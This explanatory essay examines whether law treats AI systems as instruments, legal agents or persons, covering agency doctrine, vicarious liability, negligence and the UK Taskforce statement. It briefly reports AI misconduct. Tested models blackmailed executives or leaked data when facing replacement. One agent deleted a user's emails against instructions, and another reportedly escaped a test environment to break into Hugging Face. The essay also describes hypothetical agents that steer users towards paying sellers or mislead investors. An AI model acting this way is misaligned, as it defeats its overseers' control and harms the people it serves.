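# Tool or agent: how privilege, agency, contract and product liability law classify AI systems

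## What the law means by an instrument, an agent and a person

Courts and legislatures have to decide whether an AI system is something a person uses or something that acts on a person's behalf, and the answer varies between branches of law. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant who typed his lawyers' information into the chatbot Claude had given up any protection for it, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". The same month, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons".

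Both litigants claimed the same two protections, but the quoted remarks concern different ones, so they do not directly contradict each other. Rakoff was writing about the privilege for confidential communications with a lawyer, and Patti about the separate protection for material prepared for litigation, which is harder to lose. Still, whether the law treats something as a tool, an agent or a person affects who has made a contract, who knew a fact and who must pay for an injury. Engineers use "agent" in a different sense, and switching between the two meanings without noticing causes much confusion.

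### Things, representatives and persons

An instrument is a thing a person uses, whose effects the law treats as that person's own acts. When a vending machine takes a coin and releases a can, the machine's owner has sold a drink, even if the owner is asleep. Nobody asks whether the machine consented to the sale or had the power to make it. An instrument can also be complex, or even alive. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a student article from Duke University, cites a Massachusetts case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. The dog presumably had purposes of its own, but the law still treated the robbery as the robber's act.

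A legal agent is someone who has agreed to act on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control, and who can change the principal's legal position. For example, when a sales representative signs an order for her employer, the employer, not the representative, is legally bound to deliver the goods.

A legal person is a human or organisation that can hold rights, owe duties and take part in a lawsuit under its own name. The standard non-human example is a company. Since the House of Lords decided *Salomon v Salomon* in 1896, English law has treated a registered company as separate from its members, so the company itself owns its property and owes its debts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that responsibility still leads back to humans, because a company acts through its board and its officers can be personally liable for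 what they do. Legal personality does not depend on intelligence, since the law grants it to companies, which have no minds, but not to dogs, which do.

No legal system has yet made an AI system a person. The nearest exception that Blycha and colleagues find is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that runs largely on software rules. The Marshall Islands and Wyoming allow such organisations to register as legal entities, but the law recognises the organisation and not the software inside it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, explains that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant has to find a human or a company to hold accountable. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents instead of employees, and observes that those agents,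 whatever their legal classification, can still do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them.

### What makes someone an agent

The usual American starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, and its Restatements summarize judge-made law. Courts do not have to follow them, but they often do. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal indicates that the agent is to act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees.

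Agency therefore requires assent on both sides, action for the principal's benefit, and a right of control. None of this requires paperwork, and consent can be informal or implied from conduct (Kleinberger, 2011, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*). If someone asks a neighbour to sell a bicycle for at least $200 and the neighbour agrees, the neighbour becomes an agent, even if neither of them ever thinks of it that way. But many people provide services without being agents. A plumber who mends a pipe, for example, normally has no power to commit the householder to anything.

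The relationship is also fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. The neighbour may not sell the bicycle for $250, report $200 and keep the difference. An agent must also stay within her authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Because the definition requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, the Restatement's official commentary classifies computer programs as instruments.

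An agent's power to bind a principal depends on her authority, which has two main forms. Actual authority is power that the principal has given the agent, in words or by implication. It covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown her. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who must send a document overnight, for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. One courier charges $95 and the Postal Service $75, and the assistant picks the courier because the mail has been unreliable. The choice is probably within the assistant's authority even though the principal never named that courier, because it is a reasonable reading of the instructions. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

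Apparent authority is power that a third party reasonably believes an agent has because of what the principal said or did. Suppose an employer gives a sales representative a title, business cards and a price list, but privately tells her to offer no more than 5 percent off. If she signs a contract at 10 percent off, and customers in that trade would expect her to have that much discretion, the contract still binds the employer. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, stress that the agent's conduct alone cannot create apparent authority unless the principal has, for example, made her the sole point of contact with the customer. Apparent authority can outlast her dismissal, because it ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that she acts for the employer. A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards (ratification), for instance by knowingly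 keeping its benefits.

Authority is one basis for attribution, which means treating what a person or system did as the act of someone else. The American Law Institute's chapter on "Principles of Attribution" covers both kinds of authority, along with a rule that serves a different purpose, respondeat superior, which makes an employer liable for the wrongs of its employees. This is the standard case of vicarious liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong without being at fault oneself. If a delivery driver on his round carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer owes damages even if it hired, trained and supervised him properly.

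An employer is vicariously liable only for acts an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee, for this purpose, is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. An act is outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. It is not obvious what could replace the employee's intention in this test if the "employee" were software.

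### The computer scientist's agent

In computer science, "agent" describes a kind of system, and the definition does not require a relationship with another person. Riedl and Desai define an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective function, a formal statement of its goal, to change its environment. The system observes its surroundings, selects an action, observes what the action changed, and repeats the process. Taken literally, this definition covers a thermostat. In current usage, the term means more capable software that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. The Law Commission's example is a system asked to book a holiday. It splits the job into steps, looks for accommodation within the budget, books the flights through a web browser and writes an itinerary. It might also negotiate over the room with the hotel's AI agent.

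That partly resembles a human travel agent, since lawyers and engineers both have to deal with incomplete instructions. Lawyers fill the gaps with implied authority, and engineers train the system to infer what the user would have wanted. But the technical definition, as Blycha and colleagues note, does not require the system to be a legal person or to have legal authority to act. It does not require loyalty either. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for under $500. The system finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the system has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the software is still an agent in the engineering sense because it pursued a goal and acted on the world.

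Conversely, a clerk who follows a script word for word can be a legal agent, with full power to bind her employer, while showing almost none of the independence that makes software "agentic". Economists use "agency" in a third sense, which Powell sets beside the legal one, to mean a contract under which one person engages another to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. Much of the writing on "principal-agent problems" in AI draws on that literature, and its principals and agents need not be principals and agents in law. DeMott and Tan also warn that commercial and academic usage in general may not match the legal meaning. Whether a vendor calls its product an agent or an assistant does not determine the product's legal status.

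### Whose act, whose knowledge, who pays

Arguments about whether AI is a tool or an agent tend to conflate the questions of whose act it is, whose knowledge or fault counts, and who pays.

The answers can differ even where no computer is involved. When the sales representative signs an order, the sale is her employer's act. Her knowledge of the goods generally counts as the employer's too, because the law imputes to a principal what an agent knows that relates to her duties. DeMott and Tan call this a legal fiction, and it applies only to the principal's dealings with third parties, not with the agent. When the delivery driver is careless, the carelessness is his alone, but the employer is liable for it.

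An AI system's act may count as a company's own even though nobody at the company had the state of mind that an offence requires. The Law Commission imagines a company that hands all its communications with investors to an autonomous system. The system learns that false statements about the company's products are more persuasive, and sends them out with no human checking. Even if these count as the company's statements, the relevant English offence also requires that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. No employee knew. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, which will be hard to prove if the system was carefully developed and the danger looked remote. It is therefore possible that nobody has committed a crime. If an employee had written the same messages knowing they were false, prosecutors could at least have charged that employee.

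OpenAI has relied on the point about knowledge in court. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that the company asked a federal judge in Illinois in May 2026 to dismiss a suit over a settlement that an insurer had reached with someone acting without a lawyer.

It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, not a person, and cannot have the knowledge that the tort of interfering with a contract requires. That may be right about ChatGPT, but it leaves open what OpenAI itself knew. If the program is an instrument, it is natural to look at what the people behind it knew.

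An injured person may also go uncompensated. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a household robot injures an infant while cleaning and nobody can establish why. The makers had tested it thoroughly and met every applicable standard. English courts would probably call the injury foreseeable, since the exact way it happened does not have to be foreseeable. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, so the family recovers nothing in negligence. The Commission calls such outcomes "liability gaps" and notes that they are not peculiar to AI, since many ordinary accidents also leave nobody liable. Businesses also shift costs among themselves by contract. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects companies that use AI agents to demand that vendors reimburse them for harm from unauthorised conduct, and notes that such terms do not bind consumers or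 regulators.

Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registration scheme for AI agents, divide the question into more parts. They ask who the person behind the system is, whether that person had authority and capacity, what rights and obligations follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable. Their list has no separate item for knowledge and fault, the issues that make the case of the misled investors difficult.

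### Aligned and misaligned acts

Many disputes will also involve whether a system's act stayed within what its developer, deployer or user intended or allowed. The act is aligned if it did and misaligned if it did not. The developer is the company that builds or trains the system, and the deployer is the business or person that puts it to use. These parties can want different things, so it helps to specify whose wishes are at issue. For example, a system that drafts a fraudulent invoice on request is doing what its user wants but may be breaking its developer's rules.

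Some departures are small, such as the shopping bot Riedl and Desai mention, which bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The Law Commission describes more alarming behavior in tests where a leading developer gave 16 advanced models access to email inside a fictitious company, then had the company announce that it would replace them or change its goals. Some of the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to competitors, even when expressly told not to.

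Alignment, however, is not a legal category and does not correspond closely to the legal ones. An act can be aligned but unlawful, as when a system carries out a criminal order exactly, or misaligned but harmless. A system's departure from instructions also does not by itself free the person behind it from responsibility. The sales representative who gave 10 percent off disobeyed her employer but still legally bound it. A court that concluded nobody was responsible for an act because nobody wanted it would be skipping the rules of attribution.

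Proposals for classifying AI systems fall into roughly three groups. Some lawyers treat the system as an instrument, so that whatever it does is the act of the person using it. Others would apply agency law to it, asking what authority it had and from whom, without making it a person. A third group would place duties on the system itself. It would be either a limited kind of person, able to make contracts and answer for its own conduct, or a "legal actor", a term that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports for something that has duties without being a legal person.

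## The case for treating AI as an instrument

In American law, the case for treating AI as an instrument starts with section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which limits "person" to individuals, governmental bodies, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. The official comment states that software is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell points out, however, that the comment limits this to programs "at present".

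The main reason for treating AI as an instrument is that a legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. A principal can sue a disloyal agent and recover the agent's profit, but cannot sue a program. The drafters also cited an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, cannot take part in a lawsuit, has no interests of its own, and has no will because it only follows its programming. A legislature could impose duties on machines and let them appear in court. Sommer's claims about interests and will describe the machines themselves, and newer technology might make those claims false.

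Powell thinks this has already begun to happen. On his reading, the drafters had in mind only automated systems, which carry out set functions in orderly surroundings, and not autonomous ones, which handle unanticipated events. But the drafters' own examples suggest that an instrument need not be predictable. In one, an owner trains his dog to fetch beer from a neighbourhood store, and he pays later. He owes the store for the beer even if he gave the dog no order that day. The dog is the means by which he buys, not his agent. The notes to the comment accept that animals have purposes, desires and aversions, yet the drafters still put them in the same category as inanimate objects. An instrument can therefore have some independence in how it carries out a task.

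### The instrumentality principle

Seng and Tan (2021) give the fullest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore. They respond to scholars such as Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wanted to treat software as a legal agent. Two practical reasons for doing so were to bind users to contracts their software made and to make users answer for harm it caused. Seng and Tan reply that the law can do both without treating software as an agent.

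They argue that software cannot enter into a contract, because it is not a legal person, but that a person can enter into one by using software. A sales representative who signs an order acts on her employer's behalf, whereas when a machine issues a parking ticket, only the owner of the car park acts, through the machine. Courts accepted this long before AI. In 1933, a US federal appeals court held that a coin-operated gas dispenser could bring about a sale "without any working human agency". The official comment to the main US statute on electronic transactions also calls an electronic agent a tool.

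Chopra and White thought the American cases were less consistent than this. In one, a parcel went missing from a coin-operated locker, and the court refused to hold the locker company responsible as its custodian. In another, a customer put a bag in a bank's night depository, and the court held that this did not make the bank his debtor. Chopra and White concluded that courts would not let a machine take part in a relationship that requires consent. Seng and Tan read the cases differently. On their reading, the locker company was not responsible because it lacked exclusive control of the locker's contents. In the depository case, the court found that the bank had taken custody of the bag but held that the bank had to do something further before it owed a debt. Pennsylvania's highest court later ruled that a night deposit could create such a debt. Seng and Tan's reading seems the better one,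 and it implies that neither court ruled as it did because a machine was involved.

Seng and Tan hold the user liable for accidents caused by a failure to take reasonable care "in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring" the system, not for every accident. This is compatible with treating an instrument's effects as the user's own acts, because people are not liable for everything they do. If a driver's well-maintained brakes fail without warning and he hits a pedestrian, hitting the pedestrian is his own act, but he was not negligent. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, a court would ask, for example, whether the company had tested the robot around people and whether the robot needed sensors to stop it when someone came near.

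Seng and Tan argue that agency law would make such a claim harder. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, so a court would first have to recognize the software as a legal person capable of committing one. The claimant would have to prove fault either way, and deciding whether a system stayed within its authority would require the same technical evidence about how it works. Courts can help claimants by ordering companies to disclose that evidence, or by applying *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which can require whoever controls the evidence to produce it.

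However, vicarious liability requires only that the employee was careless, whereas under the instrumentality principle the claimant has to show that the company itself was careless.

### Whether today's systems are still "weak" AI

Seng and Tan limit their argument to what they call weak AI, meaning systems that cannot solve "an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including novel ones" and have no subjective experience. Strong AI could solve such tasks, would have subjective experience, and would think consciously instead of simulating thought.

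The two scholars argue that weak AI stays within limits that humans have set, however strange its behavior looks. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket turned the wrong way 37 seconds after launch. The cause seemed unknown until investigators found a software bug. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake, but the move changed the course of the game.

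By 2026 the leading systems no longer fit the description of weak AI, at least in the range of tasks they can do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) contrasts older software agents, which had a finite set of possible responses, with agents built on large language models, which have no clear limit to the actions they can generate. It cites figures from Anthropic showing that by May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being added to its codebase and was succeeding at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks. The comparison with Ariane is also weaker now. Investigators could find the rocket's bug, but a language model has billions or trillions of numerical parameters, and Desai and Riedl acknowledge that inspecting them is a poor way to predict what the model will do.

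The other half of the test is subjective experience. There is no agreed way to detect it in a machine, and nobody has shown that current systems have it. The reservation as a whole therefore does not apply.

Seng and Tan add that even a conscious system could not be a legal agent until the law recognised it as a person, and that recognition should come with some way to make it pay. Companies, for example, have a publicly disclosed share capital and sometimes have to undergo audits. Because agency depends on legal recognition, a court can go on treating software as an instrument however capable it becomes. But this also makes the argument partly circular. A judge has good reason to refuse to call software an agent if the law does not recognise it as a person, but that does not settle whether a legislature should change the law.

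### Agency law as a list of problems to solve

Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that AI agents are tools, but they still treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". Human agents sometimes exceed their authority, favour their own interests or hide whom they work for, and an engineer can try to build software that does none of these things.

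Agency law's remedies do not transfer well to software. A human agent agrees to the role and has reason to fear a lawsuit or the loss of her pay, while software does not consent to anything and is not deterred by the threat of damages. Desai and Riedl also worry that if courts and lawmakers rely on the idea that software acts for people, companies will use it to limit their own liability, as Air Canada tried to do by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In the long run, software might gain legal personality and shield its makers from liability.

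Their alternative relies partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed formats in which one program requests something from another. A language model on its own only produces text, so to buy a book it has to produce a correctly formatted request, which ordinary software passes to the seller. The seller's system or the bank's can reject the request.

Desai and Riedl imagine a historian, Marla, who asks an AI agent to acquire any reference to an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing algorithms have driven the cheapest copy of one book up to $24 million (a figure taken from a real 2011 Amazon listing). The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit.

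This is a good answer to fears of absurdly large purchases, but it is less helpful for ordinary mistakes. If the book cost $3,000 and Marla's limit were $5,000, the payment would probably go through. She could set up alerts for large payments or dispute the charge afterwards, as Desai and Riedl suggest, but the interface does not settle the legal question of whether she or the seller bears the loss.

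Training is the other main control. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use human or automated ratings to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl argue that this makes most commercial models unlikely to plan violence or write defamatory posts unless a user works hard to get around the safeguards. But they admit that these goals leave out loyalty. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, the deploying company's instructions outrank the user's. A shopping assistant could therefore follow the rules and still steer a customer towards a more expensive product. Desai and Riedl say that such a system would be the deployer's agent in the legal sense, not the user's, which shows how hard it is to avoid the vocabulary of agency.

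They propose making loyalty one of the goals of training and telling outsiders when an AI agent is acting. They would also have the system explain its plan before taking any step it cannot reverse. If it were about to pay $150 for overnight delivery because the user called the document urgent, the user could then add a price limit.

Technical controls do not always restrain AI agents. OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, can enter any command that a person could, so limiting the list of services it knows about does not limit it much. In one case, it ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions and deleted her emails. In a more serious case, OpenAI reportedly disclosed around July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped a controlled testing environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction, according to Penningtons Manches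 Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. Such incidents weaken the claim that existing infrastructure will keep AI agents in check. They are less of a problem for the legal classification of agents as instruments, because a court could still treat the agent as OpenAI's instrument and ask whether OpenAI had contained it carefully enough.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English lawyers have reached a similar position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It published the final version of its statement on AI on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues,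 covers only unintended harm. It does not cover the formation of contracts by AI, so it supports Seng and Tan on accidents but not on contracts.

The statement does not bind any court. It is still likely to carry weight because, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters.

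The drafters define AI as "technology that is autonomous", which covers more than simple programs. They nevertheless conclude that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one person can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. An employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee negligently misuses AI.

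The final version adds a qualification about non-delegable duties, which a person cannot escape by giving the work to someone else. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is an example. If an AI system harms a patient to whom the hospital owed this duty, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the system's use. The patient then gets much of the benefit of vicarious liability, although the AI is still only an instrument.

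In most other cases, liability depends on contract or negligence. The Taskforce thinks that the developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that a system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It thinks a developer will often have a defence if someone deliberately misuses the system, just as a knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. When an AI system acts autonomously, there is no criminal to hold responsible, even though the act may also look like an independent decision.

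If nobody was at fault, the victim bears the loss. The main exception is strict liability for defective products, which in English law currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

### Several users, and a choice of means

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can have several users at once and choose how to carry out a task. Suppose a retailer offers a shopping assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant buys a customer the wrong laptop. The developer trained the model, the retailer wrote its standing instructions and the customer typed the request. If the assistant's acts are those of its "user", it is not obvious which of the three is the user.

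Chopra and White made a similar objection using eBay's automatic bidding. They distinguished three kinds of error. The bidder may set the wrong maximum price (a specification error), the software may make a contract the bidder never authorised (an induction error), or a technical fault may defeat the bidder's instructions (a malfunction). They argued that if the software were merely the bidder's instrument, the bidder would be primarily liable for all three.

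Seng and Tan reply that eBay involves at least three instruments. The seller uses one to run the auction, the bidder uses another to bid, and eBay uses a third to complete the sale. A bidder who enters the wrong maximum or a seller who describes the goods wrongly bears the cost of the mistake. eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it built and operates all the software.

This works well for bidding software, where investigators can usually find out who entered the wrong number, but less well for the shopping assistant. As Desai and Riedl explain, software combines the deployer's instructions with the user's request before sending both to the model. The wrong laptop might result from a vague request, a badly written instruction, poor training or a mixture of these.

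Negligence law can handle such mixtures better because each party answers for its own carelessness, so a court does not have to identify a single user. The Taskforce expects careless users and the developers of narrow applications to be liable more often than the developers of general-purpose models, who may be unable to foresee how others will use them. If several careless parties contributed to the same harm, a court might ask whether each made a material contribution to it, instead of requiring proof that the harm would not have happened without that party. A victim who was also careless may receive less. In a contract dispute, however, a court still has to decide who bought the laptop.

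Legislatures can also decide who is responsible. The think tank interface gives the example of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for the way it drives. The Act makes the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead, without making the car a legal person.

An AI system that chooses its own means is more like the Restatement's dog than a hammer. The dog may take any route to the store, and its owner still has to pay for the beer. Someone who gives a system a goal and leaves the method open also accepts a range of methods, including some she would not have chosen. Greater autonomy can therefore be a reason to expect more care from the people behind a system. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* similarly concludes from the Taskforce's statement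 that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

This reply fails when a system does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen and everyone involved took proper care. An employer has to pay when its courier carelessly knocks someone down, even if it trained the courier well. If it replaces the courier with a well-tested delivery robot that knocks someone down in the same way, it may owe nothing, unless a statute or a non-delegable duty applies.

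## The case for applying agency law to AI systems

If a company can avoid paying for street accidents by replacing its couriers with well-tested robots, people injured by those robots lose a protection they had before. Several legal scholars would prevent this by applying agency rules to AI systems without making them legal persons. A company that sent out a robot would then be liable for its conduct much as an employer is liable for an employee's, but the robot itself could not own property, owe anything or be a party in court.

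The idea of applying agency law to computers is older than language models. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) cites a 1997 article by John Fischer, who argued that if a business uses a computer the way it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. The drafters of the Restatement relied on Sommer's article but cited none of the earlier work that opposed their view.

Chopra and White (2011) made the first book-length case in *A legal theory for autonomous artificial agents*, which has chapters on agency, contracts, knowledge, torts and personhood. The book also argues for legal personhood, but its account of agency does not depend on it. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra describes the aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". Chopra and White suggested that programs could be "constructive agents", which the law would treat as agents even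 though they do not meet the usual conditions. Kolt offers one reading of their work in which the case for doing so grows stronger as systems become more autonomous.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) make a recent case for applying agency law to AI systems. They separate a system's legal status from the question of whose conduct its acts are, and conclude that attributing those acts to humans and companies achieves what supporters of AI personhood want in practice.

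### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that such rules could give immunity to anyone who speaks through software, because software has no intentions in the human sense.

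Their solution is to stop looking for a state of mind in the machine. The law often does this with people. A driver who tried his best is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have braked. Courts also ascribe intent to someone who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain.

Ayres and Balkin, both professors at Yale Law School, would use both techniques. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires proof that a human acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, courts would instead ask, for AI, whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Rules that are already demanding for humans would stay demanding for AI, so a company that used software to do a fiduciary's work would owe its clients the highest standard of care.

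This would change the analysis of the Law Commission's example, in which a system learns to mislead investors and nobody at the company knows. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the system write to investors without a human checking its messages. A US Senate bill from December 2023 took a similar approach to violations of securities law. It removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind, but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

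Ayres and Balkin justify the change based on the purpose of rules about intention. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person who made online threats understood that they would frighten someone, because a looser test would deter people from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking, but the people who pay the damages can be. A developer facing lawsuits might make its model refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin partly meet this concern by keeping the ordinary rules of defamation, with some adjustments, for humans who publish a chatbot's output.

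The essay is less clear about whose conduct a court should measure. Ayres and Balkin say that people should not get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Read literally, this means the delivery company is liable whenever its robot does something a careful courier would have avoided. But when they discuss a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model does not research a topic before it writes. They ask whether its makers chose the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users.

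Ayres and Balkin take the same approach to copyright. Willful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, but a language model cannot infringe willfully. They would let AI companies claim fair use only if the companies had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement, such as installing filters that block long copied passages.

If courts examine only the conduct of makers and users, the company with the well-tested robot again owes nothing, and the result is hard to distinguish from treating the robot as an instrument. Agency law makes a practical difference only if courts also assess the robot's conduct.

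### The employer analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the person or company in control of an AI system (its principal) should pay for the harm the system causes, even when the principal is not at fault. She models this on employers' liability for their employees, which usually lets a victim recover from the employer when the employee cannot pay. Lior calls AI systems "judgment-proof", meaning that they have nothing with which to pay a court's award, so she would always have the principal pay.

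She also thinks the company is the right party to bear the cost of accidents. A pedestrian can do little to protect herself from a robot she knows nothing about, while the company behind it can train it better, insure against accidents or use it less. In negligence cases, courts ask whether a company took enough care with its robots but rarely whether it used too many. A company that pays for its robots' accidents regardless of fault has a reason to consider both, which is an advantage over negligence law.

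Lior argues that some human owner or keeper has to pay whether a court compares an AI system with a dog, a product or an electronic person. She also points out a difference between AI systems and human employees that favours victims. An employer is not liable for what a courier does in his private life, but an AI system has no private life because it works for someone whenever it is switched on.

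However, employers pay only for their employees' wrongs, and Seng and Tan objected that software cannot commit a wrong. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would let a court avoid this problem by asking whether the robot moved as a careful courier would have, without deciding that the robot had breached a duty of its own. If the robot fell short, the company would pay, however well it had tested the robot.

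That rule is narrower than full strict liability, but it would preserve the protection victims have when the courier is human. It would work best where people do the same job and courts know what careful work looks like. It would be harder to apply to a system that makes thousands of trades a second.

### What a principal cannot see or control

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, as Desai and Riedl do, and combines it with the economic theory of delegation. Kolt does not ask whether courts should apply agency law to AI directly. Throughout the article, Kolt uses the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000.

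The user may not know beforehand whether the agent is good at retail, and may not be able to tell afterwards how it made its money. Economists call this information asymmetry. A human agent has a duty to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. That duty is hard to apply to software because researchers cannot reliably establish what information a model has or whether it reports that information accurately.

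The instruction also gives the agent discretion over which platform to use, which customers to approach and how to advertise. Under agency law, an agent should interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train systems to be uncertain about what their users want, which would make the systems more likely to check.

Loyalty matters because nobody can write instructions that rule out every abuse. The duty of loyalty forbids a human agent from selling a principal's confidential information, even if the principal never told the agent not to. An AI agent might use the retailer's data to train another model, and its user might never find out. Kolt considers a rule that would presume disloyalty unless the system could explain how its actions served the user.

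Agents can also delegate work. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create other agents to help it. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when she cannot reach the principal.

People usually manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A commission gives a salesperson a reason to sell, but it has no effect on software unless someone designs the software to value money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that a program built to value its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also do not help when a system has no harmful aims but does its job badly.

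AI agents are hard to monitor because they act quickly, there are many of them, and people often delegate work they could not judge themselves. Other AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways. Enforcement is also hard because a business may depend on a system too heavily to switch it off, the system may resist being shut down, and fines or disgrace do not deter it.

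These are good reasons not to aim penalties at software, but they do not show that penalties on companies fail, and Kolt's own proposals rely on companies. Kolt wants AI agents to carry identifiers and keep records of what they do, and would place liability on those who could have prevented the harm and have the resources to repair it. Under the Restatement, principals are already liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt doubts whether limiting that liability to foreseeable harm suits systems so hard to predict.

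Kolt also wants AI agents to serve interests beyond those of their users, including society's. This departs from ordinary agency law, under which an agent owes loyalty to the principal.

### Consent

Software cannot give the agreement that the Restatement requires of an agent. Kolt quotes Anthony Bellia, who wrote that if bots had actual authority, the relationship would be "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent".

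Lior replies that agency requires no formalities and can arise from the circumstances, so a system's existence and its connection with a principal are enough. This is unconvincing as an account of current law, because agency that arises from conduct normally still requires both sides to have shown agreement. The argument is stronger as a proposal for a new rule, because consent protects the agent, who takes on duties and may have to pay for breaching them. Those who favor applying agency law to AI systems do not want to sue the software, so it does not need that protection.

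An agent's apparent authority can continue after the principal dismisses the agent, so third parties' rights do not always depend on a continuing agreement. The objection that AI systems cannot consent therefore defeats the claim that they are already legal agents, but a legislature could still attribute their acts to someone as if they were.

### Nothing to lose

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law works by making it in the agent's interest to be loyal, and that an AI agent has no income, reputation or freedom to lose.

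This hardly matters to an injured outsider. Employers' liability is useful partly because many employees could not pay damages themselves, and Lior bases her case on the same fact. Deterrence can also work on the companies. Kolt notes an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI producers may care a great deal about their reputations and could train their systems accordingly.

The user is in a worse position than outsiders, because nobody can recover a secret commission from a program. If an AI agent steers its user towards a seller that pays the developer, the user has to show that the developer or some other company owed her a duty, and calling the software an agent does not establish that duty under agency law. The sanction objection does not weaken the case for compensating outsiders, but it does show that the label alone will not protect users.

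### Loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience

Cheong and colleagues go through the main duties of a legal agent and argue that current systems cannot carry any of them.

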